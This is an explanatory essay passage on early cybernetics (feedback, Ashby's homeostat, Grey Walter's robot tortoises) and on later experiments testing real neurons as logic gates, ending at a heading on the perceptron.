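McCulloch and Pitts started from neurons and worked towards behaviour. In the same year, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) to compare animals with machines by how they respond to their surroundings, leaving internal structure aside. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, the use of an action's result to correct the next action.

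### Negative feedback

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Engineers call this negative feedback, because each correction opposes the error. In positive feedback the output adds to the input, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl.

Suppose a gun points 8 degrees right of its target, and once a second a motor turns it by an amount proportional to the error. The gain is the ratio of the correction to the error. In the table, a minus sign means the gun points left of the target.

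| Second | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.5 | Gain 2.5 | Gain 1.5, with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | −12 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | −16 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −27 | −10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −60.75 | 29 |

Without a delay, each error is the previous one multiplied by (1 − gain). A gain of 0.5 halves the error every second. A gain of 1.5 carries the gun past the target, but each swing is half as large as the last, so the gun settles on the target. With a gain of 2.5, each swing is larger than the last.

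In the last column, the motor responds to the error of one second earlier. At second 2 it is still correcting for 8 degrees to the right, although the gun already points 4 degrees to the left, so it turns the gun further left. This delay lowers the limit for a stable gain from 2 to 1.

### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands aren't moving towards any particular final position. They used "teleological" more narrowly, for purposeful behaviour that negative feedback guides while it is happening. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before signals from the snake's eyes could change it.

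Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to let a future goal cause a present action. Feedback removes this difficulty, since a homing torpedo responds to its present error in course and not to the future collision. Canguilhem would insist that engineers gave the torpedo its target, but an observer can see it correct its course without knowing who built it.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Taylor objected that the definition of purpose was too wide. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, discusses Taylor's counterexamples. The definition would cover a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, because each reaches a definite relation to another event. Adding a lead weight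 to a roulette wheel would apparently give it a purpose.

Wiener and Rosenblueth replied that the weighted wheel was purposeful but passive, whereas a guided missile is active. They also asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if a car chasing a man had mechanical controls instead of a driver.

Their reply concedes a lot, because a purpose that a weighted wheel can have is not much like a human one. The narrower notion of teleological behaviour works better because it excludes the brick and the broken clock, neither of which corrects an error. But it also excludes some obvious human purposes. For example, someone can spend an afternoon looking for a key that is no longer in the house, with no signal from the key to guide the search.

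### Over-correction and tremor

Wiener and Bigelow knew from their work on controlling anti-aircraft guns that a machine can over-correct. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a device that chases a moving light. If the device turns too far one way, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more in the other direction, and eventually misses the light.

Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth and spills the water. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

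In his book *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener recalled that he and Bigelow had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot and oscillate in this way. Rosenblueth said at once that purpose tremor did, and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum. This counts in the theory's favour, because it led two people who did not know about the disorder to expect it, and Rosenblueth could have said no. But neurologists already knew about the tremor and where the damage was, so the essay predicted nothing new about patients.

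The feedback explanation of the tremor could have been tested. McCulloch noted in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that every feedback system has a closed path and a natural period, which depends on how long a signal takes to go round. If late corrections cause the tremor, a longer delay should make it slower. A tremor from a rhythm generator inside the brain would look much the same, but its speed should not depend on the delay. Rosenblueth and colleagues reported no measurements of this kind. Their claim about the cerebellum also went further than the comparison allowed, because a fault in almost any part of a control system can make it oscillate.

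### Ashby's homeostat

From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held ten conferences, chaired by McCulloch, at which mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists discussed feedback and related ideas. Wiener, von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson took part. According to *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012), similar ideas had developed in Britain, at first largely independently. British researchers put more of their effort into building machines, often at home and without funding.

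The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had his homeostat working by 16 March 1948, with help from his laboratory assistant Denis Bannister. Newspapers called it "the Robot Brain" (British Library, 2016). Its four identical units were made largely from war-surplus parts, and each had a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turned from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the other three. Those currents turned the other magnets, which changed the currents again. After a push, all four magnets returned to the centre with some settings and swung away faster and faster with others.

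A rotary switch in each unit controlled the direction and strength of an incoming current. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. If a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved the unit's switch to its next position and kept moving it until the magnet came back.

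Suppose someone wires the gun from the earlier example backwards, giving it a gain of −0.5. An error of 8 degrees then grows to 12, 18, 27, 40.5 and 60.75. An ordinary controller would keep the same gain. A controller like the homeostat would pick a new gain when the error passed 45 degrees, and keep picking new ones until the gun settled. Ashby used the example of an automatic pilot connected to an aeroplane's controls the wrong way round. He called a system that changes its own settings until it is stable "ultrastable".

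Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, reports several tests of his machine. When he reversed a connection in a single unit, the first new switch position restored stability. After a second reversal, three positions failed and the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, which he had not planned for when he built the machine. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place but unstable when he removed it. In another test, he trained one magnet to move in the opposite direction to a second. Whenever it followed the second magnet in the same direction, he "punished" the machine by forcing a third magnet to an extreme position. After two punishments, the first magnet moved the opposite way.

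Ashby thought that animals adapt by the same principle. In one of his examples, a rat in a box receives electric shocks through the floor and thrashes about until it happens to press a pedal that stops them. By about the tenth trial it usually goes straight to the pedal. Another example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. It first bends away from a cloud of irritating particles. If they keep coming, it reverses the current of water around its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and finally swims off.

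Ashby then claimed that ultrastability was "not merely plausible but necessary". If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, something must have changed overnight. It must also have stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results would not have been regular. He concluded that animals that switch from one regular way of behaving to another must contain quantities that jump between constant values, as the homeostat's switches do.

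This argument shows only that something in the animal changed and stayed changed, which any theory of learning would accept. To conclude that the animal is ultrastable, Ashby also needed the changes to happen only when it is in trouble, and each new attempt to be unrelated to the last. He included both conditions in his definition of trial and error, but the definition doesn't establish that any particular animal learns this way. *Stentor* is a doubtful case. It usually tries its responses in the same order, from mild to drastic, and once it has contracted, it contracts immediately when the particles return.

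Another difficulty is that the number of attempts needed rises steeply with the number of units. As a rough illustration, suppose that one setting in five suits each unit, that all the units must be right at once, and that every attempt changes them all. Four units would need 625 attempts on average, and twenty would need about 95 trillion. Ashby knew that a large system could not adapt like this. At the ninth Macy conference, in March 1952, he argued that environments often divide into parts that are independent for a while, so an animal could adapt to one part at a time. Bigelow was unconvinced by the machine and said that it "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson did not think invertebrates searched the way its switches did.

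Asaro (2006), in *Working Models and the Synthetic Method*, notes that Ashby had the homeostat's equations before he designed the device, and spent several years looking for hardware that would obey them. Ashby presented the homeostat as an independent test of his reasoning, but in Asaro's view it proved nothing that he could not have shown on paper. A different machine could also have served. In November 1946 Alan Turing had advised Ashby to do his experiments on the ACE, the digital computer Turing was designing, "instead of building a special machine", according to the Ashby family's site ashby.info. Ashby built the homeostat anyway, and in a later letter, which Archives Hub summarises, he told Turing that he thought the ACE could imitate it.

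### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol who studied the brain's electrical rhythms, called his robots electronic animals and the homeostat an electronic vegetable. He built the first two robots, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the Grey Walter Online Archive. He wanted to know whether complicated behaviour depends more on how richly a brain's parts are connected than on how many there are. He therefore gave each "tortoise" only two valves (vacuum tubes), which stood for two nerve cells, and two receptors: a photocell and a switch that closed when something pushed the shell.

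One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it. The photocell turned with the steering, so it always faced the way the front wheel pointed.

| Situation | Steering motor | Driving motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light in view | Full speed | Half speed | Wanders in loops |
| Moderate light | Off | Full speed | Heads for the light |
| Very bright light | Half speed | Full speed | Veers away |
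| Shell touches something | Alternates about once a second | Alternates about once a second | Butts, turns and recoils |

Moderate light affected the motors only after both valves had amplified the photocell's signal, but bright light needed only one stage of amplification. A tortoise rarely headed straight for a lamp. It drifted off course until the photocell lost the light, which restarted the steering motor and brought the wheel round again. These repeated corrections are negative feedback. Pressure on the shell connected the output of the second valve to the input of the first, and this positive feedback made the circuit oscillate. While the circuit oscillated, the tortoise could not respond to light.

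Walter described the results in psychological terms. A tortoise halfway between two equal lights went towards one of them and later moved off towards the other. The donkey in the old puzzle starves between two bales of hay, but the tortoise's turning photocell met the lights one after the other, which broke the symmetry. The tortoise did not always go first to the light it had met first. Walter called this behaviour free will, in the sense of unpredictability, and concluded that the ability to choose requires no mysterious power.

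Walter's most famous claim was about how his tortoises behaved in front of a mirror. Each tortoise had a headlamp that was lit only while the steering motor ran. When the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, the motor stopped and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the motor and lamp came on again, and the cycle repeated. Walter wrote that the tortoise jigged "like a clumsy Narcissus", and that in an animal this "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* quotes the passage, along with his admission that the dance had surprised him and that he ought to have predicted it.

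Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, checked these claims against Walter's notes, a BBC film and photographs that record the tortoises' paths as streaks of candlelight. He found enough evidence to explain how the tortoises worked, and much of it fits Walter's descriptions, but the photograph of the mirror dance does not. Elsie was carrying a lit candle, which was much brighter than her headlamp and stayed on whatever she did. Holland thinks she was probably approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and trying again. Her path also looks nothing like the drawing of the dance that Walter published in 1950. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* adds that its writer, visiting a Bristol laboratory in 2009, heard that the replica tortoises there had not reproduced the behaviour satisfactorily.

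Even a perfect mirror dance would be weak evidence of self-recognition, because a night light that switches off in bright light and on in the dark can flicker in front of a mirror for the same reason. *Self-Recognition in Primates* describes a stricter test. The psychologist Gallup let animals get used to a mirror, then secretly marked their faces where they could see the mark only by reflection. Chimpanzees and orangutans showed striking evidence of self-recognition. A tortoise could not connect a mark in the mirror with its own shell.

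Walter also designed the tortoises to recharge themselves in a hutch that contained a charger and a bright lamp. The lamp repelled a fully charged tortoise, but a tortoise's amplifiers weakened as its battery ran down, so the lamp would attract one that was nearly flat. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever succeeded. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement had no charger. In the BBC film Elsie runs straight home, but someone had almost certainly disabled her steering, and part of the film runs at double speed.

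### What a working device can prove

Asaro, drawing on the historian Roberto Cordeschi, explains how such machines could disprove the claim that only living things can seek a goal or adapt to an unexpected change. If an engineer builds a device from ordinary parts that does either, a mechanism is sufficient for that behaviour. Asaro considers this a fairly weak form of argument, but a crucial one when psychologists still had to defend mechanistic explanations.

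Building a machine tests a theory in a way that a verbal comparison cannot, because the machine will not work if the builder skips a step that nobody knows how to carry out. Other people must also be able to inspect the mechanism, to rule out a trick like that of Vaucanson's duck, which seemed to digest food but released droppings from a hidden store. Ashby's homeostat and Walter's tortoises pass this test, since both men explained their circuits and anyone could see that the machines contained no hidden operator.

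The argument shows only that an animal could work in this way. Steno had made the same point against Descartes, and von Neumann had complained to Wiener that behaviour does not reveal mechanism. The homeostat is an example of this, if Ashby was right that a digital computer could imitate it. Walter listed seven ways in which two nerve cells might be active and influence each other, and said that an observer could identify only four of them from behaviour and would have to interfere with the system to identify the other three. He nevertheless calculated that 1,000 cells could be connected in about 10 to the power 300,000 ways, and took each pattern as a possible source of different behaviour. By his own example, many of those patterns would look the same from outside. Choosing between them requires examining the animal, as McCulloch's group did a few years later when they put electrodes into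 the frog's optic nerve.

Whether a mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour also depends on how someone describes the behaviour. Two valves were enough for the tortoises to approach a lamp and get round a chair leg. They were enough for free will only if free will just means unpredictability, which would mean that dice have it too.

### Galison's and Pickering's interpretations

Galison traces cybernetics to a particular picture of the enemy. Wiener volunteered for war research in September 1940 and went on to design a device to help anti-aircraft gunners. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. Wiener's predictor analysed a plane's path over some tens of seconds and extrapolated it. Its predictions were accurate for only a couple of seconds, too short to be useful, but people who saw it work found them uncanny. Data from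 one pilot did not predict another pilot's flying very well, so the machine seemed to have learned how an individual flew.

Nobody on the ground could question an enemy bomber pilot or look inside the cockpit, so Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single feedback machine. According to Galison, he then applied the same analysis to the Allied gunner, and by 1950 to human intentions in general. This explains why it seemed natural to study behaviour without asking what was inside. That restriction was sensible for a distant pilot, but physiologists can look inside an animal.

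The history does not show that the theory is false, and it fits Wiener better than the British cyberneticians. Walter got his first idea for a goal-seeking machine from a wartime talk with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, but Craik was studying the aiming errors of air gunners, not the mind of an enemy. Walter did remark that his machines could be adapted to make a better "self-directing missile", as *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* recounts. Ashby started from homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature and other internal conditions steady, which physiologists had studied before the war.

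Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, agrees that the predictor failed and that it led Wiener to think of purpose as feedback. But in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), which is mainly about British cyberneticians, he argues that their machines were performances more than representations. Walter's robot tortoise contains no map of the room. It acts, the room affects it, and it acts again. On this view, Ashby and Walter were showing that a brain is first of all an organ for getting by in a world it cannot fully know, and their machines mattered for what they did, including things their builders had not expected.

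Pickering's account fits the mirror dance and the glass fibre well, since neither was in the original plans. It also makes the records more important, because if the machine's value lies in its performance, there must be evidence that it performed. But the account leaves out some of what Ashby wanted, because his claim that organisms must be ultrastable is a theory about animals, which is either true or false. Asaro takes a position between the two. He agrees with Pickering that working machines can surprise their makers, but regards the homeostat as a bridge between theories, because it connected trial-and-error search with the behaviour of animals that adapt. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky credited Ashby with the idea of random search, which researchers in artificial intelligence had taken up. Asaro acknowledges that the homeostat did not explain any new data about animals.

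## Real neurons tested as logic gates, 1959 to the present

In the 1950s McCulloch and Pitts turned from formal neurons to frog vision, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reported their results. Most physiologists assumed that the eye sends the brain something like a point-by-point copy of the image, which the brain then interprets. Earlier experimenters had tested the eye with small spots of light. Lettvin's group suspected that the eye itself detects certain shapes and movements. If so, the results obtained with spots could be correct but misleading.

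The paper thanks Oliver Selfridge, whose work on mechanical pattern recognisers "helped drive us" to the question that the experiment on frogs answered.

### The frog's optic nerve

The experimenters opened a small flap of bone to reach the optic nerve or the part of the brain where it ends. They laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, which keeps frogs still, and placed a grey aluminium hemisphere in front of its eye. Small magnets held discs, squares and other objects against the inside, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet outside. Meanwhile, a fine electrode recorded the impulses of single fibres, which are the axons of the retina's ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of light receptors.

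Nearly all the fibres belonged to one of four groups, and their responses changed little when the experimenters cut the light to a three-hundredth. The table gives the width of the area each fibre responded to in degrees of the frog's view. (The full moon is about half a degree wide.)

| Operation | What makes the fibre fire | Width of area | Speed of impulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detection | A sharp edge that moves into the area, even after it stops | About 2° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
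| Net convexity detection | A small dark object with a curved or pointed outline | About 7° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Moving edge detection | Any distinct edge, but only while it moves | About 12° | About 2 m/s |
| Net dimming detection | A drop in the amount of light | About 15° | About 10 m/s |

The convexity detectors were the most surprising. Each of these fibres fired when a dark object up to about 3° wide moved into its area, and kept firing if the object stopped there. A tenth of a second of darkness ended the response, which did not resume when the light returned. The fibre did not respond to a dark square 8° wide if it entered edge first, but responded strongly if it entered corner first. It did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they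 fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name suits the frog's habits, since a frog will starve among motionless food and leap at any small thing that moves like an insect. But the frogs in the experiment lay still under a cloth, so the recordings could not show whether the impulses make a frog snap at anything. In 1964 the physiologist Horace Barlow and two colleagues agreed with much of the frog work, but wrote, "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

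The evidence for the four groups is stronger than the evidence for their names. The fibres of each group end in a separate layer of the frog's brain, and each layer contains a complete map of the retina. About three months after the experimenters cut an optic nerve, its fibres had grown back into the correct layers. The grouping therefore did not depend only on which objects the experimenters chose to show.

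These findings are consistent with the theorems of 1943, because one could design a net of McCulloch-Pitts neurons that fires for small, dark, moving objects. They fit less well with the picture of the brain that accompanied the theorems, in which receptors supply simple propositions and networks of all-or-none neurons combine them. In the frog, much of the combining took place before any signal left the eye, and it did not look much like logic. Lettvin and colleagues suggested that some cells inside the retina add the voltages of receptors that react to light in opposite ways, so that a large total marks a contrast. The output was graded too, since a convexity detector fired more when the object's outline was more sharply curved. McCulloch's older idea that an impulse stands for a proposition fit the findings better, since one can read a convexity detector's impulses as "something small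 and dark has moved here".

The frog paper does not cite the 1943 paper. It says that its findings make it unlikely that frogs use a scheme McCulloch and Pitts published in 1947. That scheme was meant to explain how a brain could recognise a shape at any size, partly by enlarging or shrinking its image.

Pitts had suffered from depression for years, and Wiener had abruptly cut off contact with him in the early 1950s. The frog results may have made things worse, but the popular story that they destroyed him by showing him that nature does not run on logic relies on the memory of one friend. Lettvin recalled long afterwards that the results had disappointed Pitts, but also that Pitts would never admit it.

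### "And not" in the rabbit's retina

Some ganglion cells in a rabbit's eye fire when an object moves in one direction, called the preferred direction, and hardly at all when it moves in the opposite, or null, direction. Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, asked what kind of gate could produce this. Suppose a cell prefers motion from point A to point B. They considered two possibilities:

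- An "and" gate combines B's signal with a delayed signal from A. The two coincide only if the object passed A first.
- An "and not" gate receives A's signal and delayed inhibition from B. If the object comes from B, the inhibition arrives in time to block A's signal. If it comes from A, the signal has already got through.

In the notation of 1943 the two gates are

C(t) = A(t−2) and B(t−1)

C(t) = A(t−1) and not B(t−2).

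An "and" gate and a gate that uses inhibition would both respond to an object moving from A to B and ignore one moving from B to A, so Barlow and Levick needed stimuli that would tell them apart. A spot turned on or off at a single point made the cells fire, though an "and" gate should not fire with only one active input. When a spot moving in the null direction, from B to A, paused and set off again, the cell fired briefly, as if the inhibition had worn off during the pause.

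They then lit two narrow slits, first separately and then one after the other. With the slits about an eighth of a degree apart, one cell gave these average numbers of impulses when the slits lit up:

| Stimulus | Impulses |
|---|---|
| A alone | 5 |
| B alone | 4 |
| B, then A (null direction) | 2 |
| A, then B (preferred direction) | 13 |

If the two slits had no effect on each other, either order should produce about 9 impulses. The drop to 2 in the null direction shows inhibition, as the "and not" gate requires. But that gate cannot explain the 13 impulses in the preferred direction, because it can only remove impulses. Some facilitation must also have occurred. Barlow and Levick acknowledged this but thought facilitation less important than inhibition.

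The ganglion cells could distinguish the two directions even when Barlow and Levick exposed a strip less than half a degree wide, though a cell's whole receptive field covered several degrees. They concluded that many small direction-detecting units feed each ganglion cell, so the gate was in these units rather than in the ganglion cell itself. Comparing cells with gates was productive here because the two gates led to different predictions, and the results fit one gate's predictions poorly.

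In *Nonlinear Interactions in a Dendritic Tree*, Koch, Poggio and Torre (1983) investigated how a synapse could veto another on the same dendrite. Some inhibitory synapses barely change a resting neuron's voltage. They open channels through which the current from excitatory synapses leaks away, an effect called shunting. For a small patch of membrane, the rise in voltage above rest is

V = E gₑ / (gₑ + gᵢ + gₗ)

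Here E is the voltage rise that excitation would produce if no current leaked away, and gₑ, gᵢ and gₗ measure how easily current passes through the excitatory, inhibitory and ordinary leak channels. For example, E might be 60 millivolts and gₗ might be 1, with active synapses making gₑ 1 and gᵢ 4.

| Inhibition | Excitation | Rise in voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 mV |
| On | Off | 0 mV |
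| Off | On | 30 mV |
| On | On | 10 mV |

With a threshold of 20 millivolts, this patch computes "excitation and not inhibition". Without a threshold, inhibition divides the response to excitation by three. Koch and colleagues simulated a cat ganglion cell to find out when inhibition is strong enough to count as a veto. The inhibitory channels had to open wide enough, the inhibition had to overlap substantially in time with the excitation, and the inhibitory synapse had to lie on the direct path from the excitatory synapse to the cell body. Inhibition elsewhere on the dendrites would be much less effective. McCulloch and Pitts had assumed that one active inhibitory synapse always blocks firing, wherever it is.

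### Multiplication in a fly neuron

In an older theory of motion detection, based on insects, the detector multiplies one signal by a delayed signal from a neighbouring point. If signals can only be 0 or 1, multiplication is the same as AND. Fruit flies have T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, one for each of four directions. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (Haag, Mishra and Borst, 2017) found that every subtype of both cells boosts responses to motion in its preferred direction and suppresses responses to motion in the opposite, or null, direction. The fly uses both of Barlow and Levick's alternatives, on opposite sides of each cell's receptive field.

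Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, worked out how T4 cells do the boosting. They recorded from these cells and their input neurons in living flies and found the following sequence:

1. In darkness an input neuron called Mi9 is continuously active. It releases glutamate, which opens chloride channels in the T4 cell and shunts any excitation.
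2. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction reaches Mi9's part of the view first and silences it.
3. The chloride channels close, and the T4 cell's electrical resistance rises to about 147% of its starting value.
4. The edge reaches the next part of the view, where other neurons excite the T4 cell. Because of the higher resistance, the same current changes the voltage more.

The shunting table above also describes this arrangement. Inhibition is on at the start. Removing it alone does nothing, and adding excitation alone produces 10 millivolts, but doing both produces 30. This is "and not" if active inhibition counts as an input, and something close to "and" if the absence of inhibition does. Shannon's switches had the same ambiguity. Mi9 also serves as the constantly active neuron that McCulloch and Pitts needed for NOT.

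The experimenters tested the mechanism by genetically reducing the chloride channel in T4 cells. An edge moving 60° away from the preferred direction then produced about 90% of the maximum response, compared with 73% in normal cells. Flies with the channel reduced in both T4 and T5 cells turned too far in response to bright edges, but not dark ones, and had trouble keeping a vertical bar in front of them. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because changing one part of it altered both the cell and the animal's behaviour in the expected way. The operation is useful to the fly because it is graded. A model in which voltages simply spread and leak, with no threshold in the T4 cell, reproduced the recordings.

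### Exclusive OR in circuits and in single cells

In *An experimental evidence-based computational paradigm for new logic-gates in neuronal activity* (2013), Vardi, Guberman and colleagues describe logic gates they built from living neurons. They grew neurons from newborn rats on an array of electrodes, suppressed the natural synapses with drugs, and mostly used timed electrical pulses in place of connections. With suitable delays and pulse strengths, small circuits acted as AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR (XOR) gates. A McCulloch-Pitts net needs two layers to compute XOR.

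The gates' functions changed with use. A neuron stimulated ten times a second responds slightly later each time, typically by a few millionths of a second, and these delays add up along a chain. The AND gate needed two weak pulses to arrive within about half a millisecond of each other. As the delays drifted, it went from never firing to working as an AND gate, and then back to never firing. In *A computational paradigm for dynamic logic-gates in neuronal activity*, Goldental, Guberman and colleagues (2014) proposed that the brain's own logic gates have truth tables that change with use. The drift is a real property of neurons and is hard to reconcile with any theory that assumes fixed delays. But the experimenters supplied the wiring, so these circuits cannot show that brains contain such gates.

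The evidence for exclusive OR within one cell comes from tissue that surgeons removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, put one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its main dendrite. The dendrites produced their own impulses, carried by calcium, which were largest when the injected current was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it increased, contrary to the all-or-none law. On the average fitted curve, a current 39% above threshold reduces the impulse to 37% of its full size, and a current twice the threshold reduces it to about 8%.

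A dendrite computes exclusive OR if two groups of synapses each supply roughly the threshold current. Either group alone produces a large dendritic impulse, but both together supply too much current and produce a small one. Gidon and colleagues showed this in a computer model with 25 excitatory synapses in each group. Adding inhibition restored the large impulse by reducing the excess excitation.

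The researchers recorded the shrinking impulses in real dendrites, but demonstrated exclusive OR only in the model. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic impulses triggered no impulse in the cell body. Among 12 cells in which they repeatedly triggered one, only 4 fired less as the dendritic current increased. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* credits these cells with network-like capabilities beyond those of rat neurons, which is more than the recordings show. In a news report that ECN Berlin reposted, Matthew Larkum, the study's senior researcher, said scientists knew almost nothing about these dendrites in other species and lacked information about how they operate when the whole brain is active.

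In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) simulated human neurons of three shapes and varied the timing of the inputs. With irregular, unsynchronised input, the exclusive-OR pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs in every condition they repeated. Strong combined input held the dendrite at a high voltage, which stopped it from producing further impulses. When all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant, the voltage fell back too quickly and the pattern disappeared. McCulloch and Pitts's gates, by contrast, need their inputs to arrive together. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has yet confirmed the full mechanism in living neurons.

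### Measuring a neuron by the depth of a network

Exclusive OR is a single function of two inputs, while a cortical neuron has thousands of inputs. Another approach is to ask how large an artificial network must be to imitate the whole cell. Each unit in such a network adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, so it descends from the 1943 neuron. The units usually sit in layers, and the number of layers is the network's depth. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a network needed at least two layers to predict a pyramidal cell's output, one for the cell's dendrites and one for its body.

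In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a rat cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its impulses to the millisecond. The networks needed about five to eight layers to imitate the neuron well. When the researchers removed NMDA channels from the simulated neuron, one hidden layer between input and output was enough. NMDA channels pass much more current when the membrane is already partly excited, so neighbouring inputs can strengthen each other.

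McCulloch and Pitts used a simple unit to represent a neuron, and researchers now use its descendant to measure how complicated a neuron is. Large enough networks can imitate a great many input-output relations, and the depth needed depends on the type of network, its training and the accuracy required. A depth of seven therefore does not mean that the cell has seven corresponding parts. The effect of the NMDA channels is more informative than the depth, because it links the difficulty of imitating the cell to a particular part of it.

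Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a cell from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, with 2,200 inputs like those it would receive as an animal ran round a track. A model with two layers of simple units accounted for 96% of the variation in the cell body's voltage below the firing threshold, roughly matching much deeper networks.

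Their simple model failed to predict the small, brief voltage bumps caused by impulses in the dendrites. These bumps contributed little to the average voltage but strongly influenced when the cell fired. Adding layers did not solve the problem. To predict the bumps well, Kim and colleagues had to give the units internal dynamics, so that a unit could respond briefly to an input that continued. Much of the disagreement about how complicated a neuron is therefore depends on whether one wants to predict its average voltage or the timing of its impulses. Both studies imitated simulated neurons, so their results can only be as realistic as those simulations.

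### A fly brain made of simple neurons

The best case for simple units comes from a model of an entire brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, reconstructed from electron microscope images of a fruit fly's brain. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage, which leaks away over time, and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. It has no dendrites or special channels. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted chemical transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

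Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which other neurons fired, including those that extend the fly's mouthparts. They did the same for water taste and for the circuit a fly uses to clean its antennae. Then they compared the results with real flies, in some cases using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. About nine in ten of the predictions they checked agreed with the experiments. Nobody had adjusted the model's individual connections to produce feeding or grooming, so it could easily have failed. The wiring diagram evidently contains most of the information needed to predict these behaviours, and the details of each neuron matter much less.

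But the predictions mostly concerned which neurons become active and whether a movement starts. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so it has no counterpart to Mi9's steady activity in the dark. They also add their inputs, so none can multiply as a T4 cell does. A network of such units might still detect motion another way, but it could not have predicted what happens to a fly's steering when its T4 cells lose a chloride channel.

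A simple threshold unit is therefore enough to trace which neurons a signal will reach, and often to predict whether the signal will trigger a simple behaviour. Predicting exactly when a cortical cell fires, or the effect of a drug or mutation that alters one of its channels, requires a model with the dendrites and channels that McCulloch and Pitts left out.

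## Networks that learn, and the search for their learning rule in the brain

McCulloch and Pitts could construct a net for any behaviour that their logical formulas could describe, but a designer had to write the formula first. Their nets could not find the right connections from examples, and even their loop that imitated learning kept the wiring fixed. Over the next four decades, other researchers supplied rules for changing connections. Neuroscientists then began looking in the brain for the most successful of these rules, backpropagation, which comes from calculus rather than observations of neurons.

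### Hebb's postulate

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). If cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, he suggested, some lasting change in one or both cells makes A better at firing B. A simple modern version is

Δw = η x y

Here x is the activity of A, y is the activity of B, w is the strength of the synapse between them and Δw is the change in that strength. The learning rate η sets the size of each change.

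Hebb made a claim about real synapses, so physiologists could test it. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of stimulation strengthened synapses in a rabbit's hippocampus for hours. Later experiments showed that this strengthening usually depends on activity on both sides of the synapse.

The formula works less well for training a network. If activities are never negative, the weights can only grow. The rule also doesn't depend on whether B should have fired, so it strengthens synapses that contribute to wrong answers as well as those that contribute to right ones.

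### The perceptron

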